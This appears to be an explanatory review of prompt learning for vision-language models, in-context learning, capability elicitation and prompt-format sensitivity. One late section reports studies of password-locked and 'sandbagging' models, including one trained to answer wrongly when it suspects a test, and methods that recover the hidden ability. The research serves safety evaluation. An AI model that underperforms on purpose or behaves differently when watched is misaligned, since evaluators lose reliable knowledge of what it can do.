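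With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written templates by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on satellite images but only 4.8 on ImageNet, from 58.18% to 62.95% with a small CLIP model. Part of this advantage comes from the labelled images, which the templates don't use. A linear classifier trained on the same images is a fairer comparison. It did about as well as CoOp on satellite images and textures, but reached only 55.87% on ImageNet, below the hand-written template.

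### The loss on new classes

CoOp fits its vectors to particular classes, so they may not suit others. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, 2022) divided the classes of each dataset into two halves. They trained on 16 images per class from the first half and tested on each half separately. They also introduced an improved method, CoCoOp.

| Test | Hand-written | CoOp | CoCoOp |
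|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classes, average of 11 datasets | 69.34% | 82.69% | 80.47% |
| New classes, average of 11 datasets | 74.22% | 63.22% | 71.69% |
| New classes, ImageNet | 68.14% | 67.88% | 70.43% |
| New classes, flowers | 77.80% | 59.67% | 71.75% |
| New classes, textures | 59.90% | 41.18% | 56.00% |
| New classes, aircraft models | 36.29% | 22.30% | 23.71% |

CoOp was 13 points more accurate than hand-written templates on the half of the classes it was trained on, but 11 points less accurate on the new half. When CLIP had to choose among all the classes at once, CoOp's accuracy was 65.55%, barely above the 65.22% of the templates, which needed no training images. The comparison slightly favors the templates because their creators tuned them knowing all the classes, but that is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

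The learned vectors transferred better to new kinds of images than to new classes. Vectors trained on ImageNet photographs also raised accuracy on sketches of the same classes, from 46.15% to 47.99%, and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, from 73.96% to 75.21%.

CoCoOp makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network $h$ takes the photograph's embedding $f(I)$, and CoCoOp adds the result to every vector:

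$$v_m(I)=v_m+h(f(I))$$

Zhou and colleagues argue that this shifts training away from a specific set of classes and towards describing each picture. With four vectors, CoCoOp trains 34,816 numbers and CoOp trains 2,048. To check whether size alone explained the improvement, they tested a version of CoOp with 60 vectors and 30,720 numbers. It scored 65.34% on new ImageNet classes, lower than CoOp's score with four vectors.

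CoCoOp recovered most of the accuracy lost on new classes, but it still did worse than hand-written templates on 7 of the 11 datasets. It is also slow because it encodes every label again for every image, which for ImageNet means 1,000 prompts per image.

### Prompts on the image side

None of these prompts changes the photograph's embedding, so if the image encoder has discarded the detail that separates two aircraft models, no text prompt can restore it. A prompt on the image side can influence the encoding before that detail is lost.

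Xiao and colleagues distinguish two places to put a learned prompt. *Visual prompting* changes the pixels before they reach the encoder, for example by laying a trained pattern over the picture. *Visual prompt tuning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves the picture unchanged and inserts trained vectors among the embeddings of its patches. The shallow version inserts them only at the first layer, and the deep version inserts new ones at every layer. In an encoder with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, ten prompt vectors would add 7,680 trained numbers in the shallow version and 92,160 in the deep one.

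Pixel prompts have the advantage that they can work on a model that is available only through an online service. The developer can't pass errors back through such a model, but can estimate which way to change the pattern $\theta$ by trying two slightly different versions:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\alpha\Delta)-L(\theta-\alpha\Delta)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a random list of +1s and −1s and $\alpha$ is a small step. If adding $\Delta$ gives a larger error than subtracting it, the developer moves the pattern away from $\Delta$, then repeats with a new random list. Each estimate is rough, so this takes many queries.

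Prompts inside the encoder require access to the model. Xiao and colleagues point out that training them also saves less memory than their size suggests. The error still has to be passed back through the whole encoder, which requires storing the encoder's intermediate results, and these usually take up most of the memory.

**Adjusting a prompt at test time.** New images usually lack labels, so CoOp's training objective can't be used on them. OT-VP, one of the methods Xiao and colleagues describe, learns a single pixel pattern for a new kind of image by making those images' overall distribution match a familiar one. PASS, another of these methods, adapts a prompt to the style and shapes in medical images while the segmentation model stays frozen.

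### Prompts in both encoders

MaPLe, a 2023 method by Khattak and colleagues, trains prompts in CLIP's text encoder and uses a linear layer to derive the image encoder's prompts from them. In the same test as CoOp and CoCoOp, it reached 82.28% accuracy on trained classes and 75.14% on new ones. It slightly outperformed the hand-written templates on new classes and kept almost all of CoOp's gain on trained ones.

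In MaPLe, the text prompts influence the image prompts but not the reverse. *Deeply Coupled Cross-Modal Prompt Learning* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) made the influence mutual by computing each layer's prompts from the previous layer's prompts in both encoders. Trained and tested on the same classes, this method beat MaPLe by 1.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the number of training images. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method used 16 prompt vectors and usually 20 passes through the data, while MaPLe used two vectors and five passes.

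Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar (2026), in *ProCAP*, developed the idea further in September 2026. ProCAP has three main additions to MaPLe:

1. At each of nine layers, the image prompts draw on the text prompts through cross-attention, and the text prompts draw on the image prompts.
2. During training, ProCAP adds random noise to the prompts and penalises large values, so that they fit less closely to the few training images.
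3. A second training objective pulls each image's features towards those of its class name and away from the others.

ProCAP scored 85.43% on trained classes and 77.61% on new ones. More than two-fifths of its average gain over MaPLe on new classes came from a satellite-image dataset with only five new classes. On new ImageNet classes, it scored 70.00%, slightly below MaPLe's 70.54%.

ProCAP's lead over other recent methods is small. Researchers usually combine the two accuracies into their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. ProCAP scores 81.33% on this measure and SkipT, a 2025 method, scores 81.11%. The difference is about the size of ProCAP's own variation between training runs. Another 2026 method, HI²MA, is slightly more accurate on new classes, at 77.96%.

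The cross-attention that gives ProCAP its name also contributes little. Removing it lowered the average score on four datasets from 84.86 to 84.21, and removing any other single component lowered it by less than a point. A MaPLe-style version without any of the additions scored 79.46, so most of the improvement must come from several changes together, perhaps including differences in training that the test didn't isolate.

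### Can people read a learned prompt?

CoOp's 16 trained vectors don't translate into a better written template. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each vector, some fitted the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets or "enjoyed" for food, but most didn't, and together they made no sense. On ImageNet, the list began "potd", "that", "filmed", "fruit".

When training started from the embeddings of "a photo of a", the words nearest to the learned prompt were mostly still those four. A learned prompt can therefore look like the original template but classify images differently, so its nearest words are a poor guide to what it does.

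Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, examined the output of the text encoder instead of the separate vectors. They approximated each class's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of words from a list of 10,000 common words, then compared the ten highest-weighted words before and after CoOp's training. On average, 1.6 of the original ten stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. For the satellite class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" moved up. Other classes kept more of their meaning. For a Fiat convertible, "Fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, though "typewriter" also rose.

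The method may exaggerate the change. Many words have similar embeddings, so one can replace another in the sum even if the class's embedding has barely moved. A close approximation took about 450 words, which is too many to read as an explanation. Both attempts suggest that people can't reliably read a learned prompt. Its vectors could still be meaningful, since a useful direction in the embedding space may have no short name.

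### Can prompt learning match changing the weights?

With few training images, learning a prompt can work better than fine-tuning the model. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%, while learning a prompt with CoOp raised it to 62.95%. But the drop reflects that fine-tuning recipe more than the limits of changing weights.

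The evidence from large language models suggests the opposite. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared prefix-tuning with LoRA, a common method that adds small trained matrices to a model's frozen weights. LoRA scored about 21 points higher on average across six settings, although both methods trained a similar number of parameters.

**Why a prefix is limited.** Petrov and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. An attention layer takes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so when a prefix vector $s$ takes a share $a_i$ of the weight at position $i$, the other weights all shrink by the same factor. If $t_i$ was the layer's output before, it becomes

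$$t_i'=(1-a_i)\,t_i+a_i\,W_V s$$

where $W_V$ is one of the layer's fixed matrices. Suppose a position gave 60% of its weight to "crane" and 40% to "river". A prefix that takes half leaves 30% and 20%, so "crane" still counts one and a half times as much as "river". The prefix can only add a vector whose direction is the same for every input. Fine-tuning can change the 60 and the 40 themselves.

One test of this used a tiny network that had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0%. However, when a network had already learned four tasks and chose among them at random, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

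In a 40-layer network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a completely new one. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit, that prompt tuning can fail to make a one-layer network memorise certain datasets of just two examples.

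The formula is exact for a single layer. In a deep network, the vector that the prefix adds at one layer changes the input to the next, and so can change the attention weights there. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect remains restricted. Wang and colleagues measured it in large language models and found that prefixes changed the attention weights considerably, yet still performed badly. They attribute the poor performance to the share $a_i$, arguing that a long prefix takes so much weight that the input counts for too little, while a short prefix has hardly any effect on a long input. When they moved the trained part outside this weighted average, their version became competitive with LoRA. This supports their explanation, although the change also gave the trained part a more flexible form than a prefix.

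Other theorems seem to contradict the limit. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) showed that even random, untrained weights are enough for a broad class of smooth functions.

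Hsu and Lai's construction explains how this is possible. Their soft prompt makes the attention layer average a set of stored values, giving more weight to those that belong to inputs like the current one. The prompt therefore stores the function much like a table of answers, and the layer doesn't have to change how it weighs parts of the input against each other. But a better approximation can require a longer prompt, larger numbers or a wider network. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review of such proofs, adds that training may not find a suitable prefix even if one exists.

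In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to predict coin flips, with a new randomly biased coin for each sequence. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six learned vectors made the networks' predictions as good as possible, and better than any prompt of six actual flips did.

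When each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, no prompt worked as well as changing the networks' weights, which solved the problem. Prompts fell short even though the networks had been trained on coins like both of these. A prompt acts like evidence about the coin, and more evidence narrows the prediction towards a single bias, so a prompt can't leave the network undecided between exactly two.

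## Does a prompt teach a model something or draw out what it already has?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. If prompts can teach, more or better examples might fix a prompt that fails. If they can only select among tasks the model has already learned, no wording will produce an ability the model didn't gain in training.

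### Selecting a task from pretraining

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task the text belongs to. When GPT-3 is given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", its most likely next word is "Polish". GPT-3 had probably already learned this pattern from ordinary documents such as biographies, which often give a name and then a nationality, although few of them list one person after another like this.

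For a set of possible tasks $t$, a prompt $c$ and an answer $y$, the idea is

$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_t P(y\mid t,c)\,P(t\mid c),\qquad P(t\mid c)\propto P(t)\,P(c\mid t)$$

$P(t)$ is how common task $t$ was in pretraining, and $P(c\mid t)$ is how likely the prompt $c$ would be if $t$ were the task. The model's answer is an average over tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt.

Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, giving a person's occupation and giving their nationality, and that pretraining makes occupation four times as common. Suppose also that a line like "Albert Einstein was German" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. Finally, let "Polish" have a probability of 70% for Curie under the nationality task and 5% under the other. (All these values are invented.) Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of nationality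 by six:

| Examples in the prompt | Occupation | Nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 69% |

The examples contain nothing about Curie. They make "Polish" more likely only by giving more weight to a task that already produced it.

Even a wrong example can help. "Albert Einstein was Indian" is unlikely under both tasks, but much more likely in a list of nationalities. If its probability is 0.01 under the nationality task and 0.001 under the other, the example raises the probability of the nationality task from 20% to 71%. But a task that starts with zero probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

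Xie and colleagues tested this last point with small networks trained on artificial text, in which five hidden "concepts" determined which tokens tended to follow which. The networks predicted well from examples of those five concepts, and more or longer examples helped. They failed when the examples came from five new concepts. Networks whose training text had followed only one concept also failed to learn from examples, presumably because their training had not involved telling concepts apart.

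The formula only approximates how real language models behave. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian prediction must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, if a model generates one more example and predicts again, its prediction should stay the same on average, because a Bayesian prediction already averages over everything that might come next. A model can violate this property and still identify tasks roughly as the formula describes.

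### Examples with random labels

If a prompt mainly selects a task, wrong labels in the examples should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on GPT-3 and five smaller language models, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put examples in the prompt, usually 16, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

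Other changes to the examples did more damage:

| Change | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | 0–5 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences instead of the task's own inputs | 3–16 points lower |
| Random English words instead of the labels | 5–16 points lower |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no examples, or worse |

The last three rows come from fewer models and datasets, and there were exceptions. Still, the examples seem to help mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out together. The same was true of Frozen, which gained from examples even after training on blacked-out images.

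When there are only two labels to choose from, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four cases, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit. But the labels did matter for some models and tasks. In the fourth case, classification with the model GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10 points. On a dataset of financial news, random labels alone lowered the same model's score by almost 14 points.

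Min and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, though they do learn in the looser sense of adapting to the format and the kind of text. But nearly all the tasks were familiar, such as judging the tone of a review, and a model that can already do a task has little reason to rely on the labels. The experiment shows that the models didn't need to learn from the labels, but it doesn't settle whether they could.

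### Misleading instructions

The same question applies to instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models could tell if the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. Some prompts asked this directly ("Are we justified in saying..."). Others asked something else, such as whether the text was grammatical, or put an irrelevant remark about soup stock between the sentences.

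T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, was 78% accurate both with one of the proper instructions and with a prompt that asked about grammar. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. GPT-3, with 16 examples in its prompt, did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions, but worse with no instruction.

In most of their other experiments, Webson and Pavlick changed the models' weights by training them on up to 256 examples with each instruction, so those results provide weaker evidence about prompting frozen models. The grammar result is also one of the more extreme cases. On average, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. But the wording of the allowed answers often mattered more than the instruction. A smaller model learned faster from an irrelevant question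 with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a correct instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that paid volunteers could do well despite irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant remark about Middle English, 79% of people's answers were right for the original task, compared with 67% to 83% for four models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which seems a natural guess when someone shows two sentences and wants a yes or no.

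People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the original task had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on it, so they ignored what the prompt asked. Across all the misleading prompts, however, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models, although its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Tests with irrelevant instructions are therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand prompts, but tests with misleading ones can show that a model is falling back on a familiar task.

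### Learning from the examples after all

Testing whether a model can learn from the labels in a prompt requires labels that contradict what it learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the answers against the true labels. On a two-way task, a model unaffected by the swap keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows the swapped labels drops far below 50%.

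With swapped labels in the prompt, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually gave the swapped label. The largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, and small models hardly changed. Swapped labels are easier to learn from than random ones because they follow a consistent rule. This consistency and the size of the models may explain part of the difference from the results of Min and colleagues.

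Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", words unrelated to the task. This greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but had little effect on large ones. On one dataset, versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the version with 540 billion weights did much better.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, which is identifying a known task from the examples, from task learning, which is picking up a new link between inputs and labels. In their tests, larger models and more examples improved task learning but not task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more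 strongly learned less well from examples.

Instruction tuning can shift the balance towards recognition. With all labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. They did better than plain PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. So tuning improved learning from examples but also made the models rely more on the ordinary meanings of words. The kind of tuning probably matters, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols. Afterwards the models followed swapped labels much better, although the training included none.

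*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that small models still struggled to follow inverted labels. On film reviews, about 52% of their answers matched the inverted label, which is close to guessing. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this adds no evidence because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible when there are only two labels.

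**Made-up grammar.** Experiments that swap labels still use a task the model knows. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inventing word endings. In one prompt, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt then shows three combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so no model can have memorised the answer in pretraining.

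Of 17 language models, eight clearly preferred the right form, six clearly preferred the copy, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which form a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its pretraining. At each stage, they kept the model from using one part of the prompt and measured how much its preference changed. At first the nearest example mattered most. The requested word, "many", became more important somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and at about 3.6 trillion the model could write the right form without a list of options.

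This suggests that a prompt can both teach and select. Here the prompt supplies new information, the endings, while pretraining supplies the skill of applying definitions. A supporter of Xie and colleagues could call "apply the definitions above" a task from pretraining, so the formula would still hold. But if tasks can be that general, a model can select one and still learn something new from the prompt.

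Longer material is harder to learn from. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require learning new knowledge from documents in the prompt. GPT-5.1, the best model in its February 2026 results, solved 23.7% of them. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

### From text examples to an image

A vision-language model can receive the same task as text examples, image examples or an instruction. If a prompt selects a task, all three might lead to a similar state inside the model. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested this by moving such a state from one run of a model to another, a technique known as patching. For the task of naming a country's capital, it works like this:

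1. The model receives five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", in a question-and-answer format.
2. The researchers record the model's internal state at one layer, at the token just before an answer should begin. This list of numbers is the task vector.
3. In a new run, the model receives only a picture of a flag, with no examples and no instruction.
4. At the same layer and the matching position, the researchers replace the model's state with the task vector.
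5. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check whether the first token of the answer is right.

The other five tasks were naming a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for its young, and the colour and flavour of a food. The researchers used separate test questions to pick the best layer for each model. The table shows accuracy on pictures, averaged over the six tasks.

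| What the model receives with the picture | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |

Ordinary prompts with text examples hardly worked, given that always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. The models often described the picture instead of doing the task. The same examples had produced a usable task vector, so the models had identified the task but failed to apply it to the picture, a step that patching supplied.

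The task vector also can't have contained the answers, because the flag in the test belonged to a country that wasn't among the five examples. Its capital had to come from the model's weights. This is good evidence for selection, at least for familiar facts. It doesn't show whether a task vector could carry a new rule, such as the invented word endings.

Task vectors also transferred between models. LLaVA-v1.5 was built from a text-only language model called Vicuna, and Idefics2 from one called Mistral. Vectors from these text-only models worked slightly better on pictures than the vision-language models' own, at 37% against 32% for LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% against 51% for Idefics2. Training on images apparently left much of how the original models represent tasks unchanged.

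Written instructions also produced task vectors. In Idefics2, a vector from a single instruction worked about as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two worked better than either alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general while the examples show the form of the answer.

In the middle layers, the vocabulary words nearest to the model's internal state included "headquarters" for capitals and "currency" for currencies, whether the examples were text or images. In the last layers, the nearest words were the answer itself. Image examples produced less clear words, probably because the model first had to recognise what each picture showed. For the flavour of foods, the nearest words from image examples included "yes", "none" and "anger".

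*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that task vectors, the states that can carry a task into another run, appear only at certain tokens in the prompt. The general type of task, however, was readable throughout the prompt. This fits with Luo and colleagues' choice to take the state just before an answer.

How much patching helps depends on the test. In a second set of tasks, based on questions like "What is the man holding?", the text examples were detailed descriptions of photographs. Idefics2 reached 63% with ordinary prompting on these tasks, and patching added only six points. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may handle mixed prompts better. Patching also requires access to a model's internal states, which users of an online service don't have.

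### Abilities that prompts fail to bring out

A model may fail at a task even though it has the ability to do it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability when it gives good answers to typical inputs for a task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. For translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary isn't, because the prompt would then supply the capability.

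Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Methods for this are hard to test on ordinary models, since nobody knows what abilities remain hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with abilities they had hidden themselves:

1. They took a capable model with about 7 billion weights and, for most tasks, trained it further to do the task as well as possible.
2. They trained a much weaker model to attempt the same task.
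3. They then trained a locked model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and the weak model's answers when it contained no password or a wrong one.
4. They tried to recover the strong performance by further training, without using the password.

The main password was an ordinary-looking sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Anyone who didn't know the password would have thought the locked model was weak.

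Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually undid the lock. These are the results for the four main tasks:

| Task | Recovery through good demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics problems | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Most of the ability, from a few hundred |
| Explaining errors in code | Partial, however many demonstrations |

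One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked ability in the other areas, and in some tests they unlocked abilities that were behind a different password.

In three situations, the method failed to recover the locked model's full ability. Explanations of code errors improved quickly but stopped improving well below that point. Training on the strong model's own explanations recovered nearly everything, so the demonstrations were probably hard for the locked model to imitate. Demonstrations from a mediocre model gave only partial recovery. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of showing good ones, which worked when the locked model sometimes got things right by itself. It failed on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a partner so weak that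 it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

An ability hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than one locked behind a password, because a password is a simple switch. Small networks trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that had it added later. Greenblatt and colleagues also did nothing to make the locks hard to break.

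**Locks without a password.** Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered locked abilities by a method closer to patching. They compared a model's internal states when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found the direction $v$ that separates the two. During a new run, they changed the state $h$ to

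$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t\,v$$

where $t$ is the typical value along $v$ when the model answers honestly. Only that one component of the state changes. Applied at a few layers, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, without changing their weights. (Values above 100% mean that the model did slightly better than it had with the password.)

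Another of their models had no password; instead, they rewarded it for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that it was being tested. It answered 85% of science questions correctly without such a hint and 4% with one, even though the hints had new wording. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a score of 4% suggests that the model could tell which answers were right. Changing the model's internal state recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

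The method is limited in practice because it needs examples of the model answering honestly. For the password-locked models, these came from using the password, so a tester who doesn't know it would have to get honest answers some other way. The method also failed on models with a more complex kind of lock and was less reliable for writing code.

### What a tester can conclude

A model's success with a prompt shows that it can produce the right answers under that prompt, provided there are enough questions to rule out luck and the prompt doesn't contain the answers. It doesn't always show that the model did what the prompt asked. T0++ gave good answers after a question about grammar, but this doesn't show that it can judge grammar. To find out which task a model is doing, a tester needs questions whose answers differ between the possible tasks, like the sentence pairs in the study by Webson,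 Loo and colleagues.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a prompt may not draw out what the model can do. Idefics2 scored 18% on the six picture tasks with text examples, but 43% with image examples and 51% with patching. The image can also cause a failure, as when a photograph has too few tokens for the model to read small lettering.

Trying more prompts helps rule out an ability only up to a point. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a good prompt would bring it out 70% of the time if it is there. One failure lowers the chance to 23%, and five independent failures lower it to 0.2%. Now suppose that one in ten models with the ability would not show it under any prompt the tester might try. Five failures then leave a 9% chance that the model has the ability, and a thousand failures would still leave 9%.

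This is why Le and colleagues treat results from tests that only vary the prompt as a lower bound on a model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that major AI companies planned to also use fine-tuning when testing for dangerous capabilities. A model that still fails after training on good demonstrations is more likely to lack the ability. But failure after training may still understate what a model can do if only mediocre demonstrations are available or the model can't imitate them.

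## How sensitive are language models to wording, and how much of that is measurement error?

Different prompts for the same task usually produce different scores. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Most research on it uses text-only models and questions with known answers, so that any effect can be measured as a change in accuracy.

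### Swings from formatting alone

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, colons and the style of numbering. They measured a model's spread on each task:

$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i)-\min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with format $p_i$. Across 53 tasks and several models, ten random formats gave a median spread of 7.5 percentage points. Some tasks had far larger spreads, up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

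One task was to sort passages by whether their stereotype was about gender, profession, race or religion. A smaller LLaMA-2 model got 4.3% right when the prompt labelled its parts "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so with the colons the model was probably choosing one uncommon category nearly every time.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in a different format. Making small edits one after another was also an unreliable way to improve a prompt. Over two successive edits, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in only about a third of cases, no more often than if the three scores had come in random order.

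Testing hundreds of formats on every question takes many model calls, so Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, tries each format on a few questions at a time. It uses half of its calls on the formats that seem most likely to be best and half on those that seem most likely to be worst. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats, and a maximum of 56.

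The spread between the best and worst formats is hard to compare across studies, because adding a format can widen the true spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least five points to the spread for about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, doesn't grow in this way.

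Other early studies found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews one that collected 6.5 million results from 20 models, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. In another, the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat was 45 points. This 70-billion-weight model's scores varied slightly more than those of the 7-billion-weight version.

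### Is the scoring to blame?

Sclar and colleagues scored most answers by checking which permitted option the model assigned the highest probability. For GPT-3.5, they checked whether the reply began with the expected answer. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in another form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. For example, a common scoring rule for questions about stories gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years".

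Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels ("A)", "[A]" or "1.") and the form of the reply; some required a set phrase such as "I have chosen option B". They scored the answers twice, once with the usual rigid method and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

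On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

The judge also made model rankings more consistent across templates. This table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates rank the models identically.

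| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column looks better partly because it adds three commercial models. If these are clearly stronger than the open ones, they will rank highest with any template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models still depended a lot on the template, perhaps because their scores were close together.

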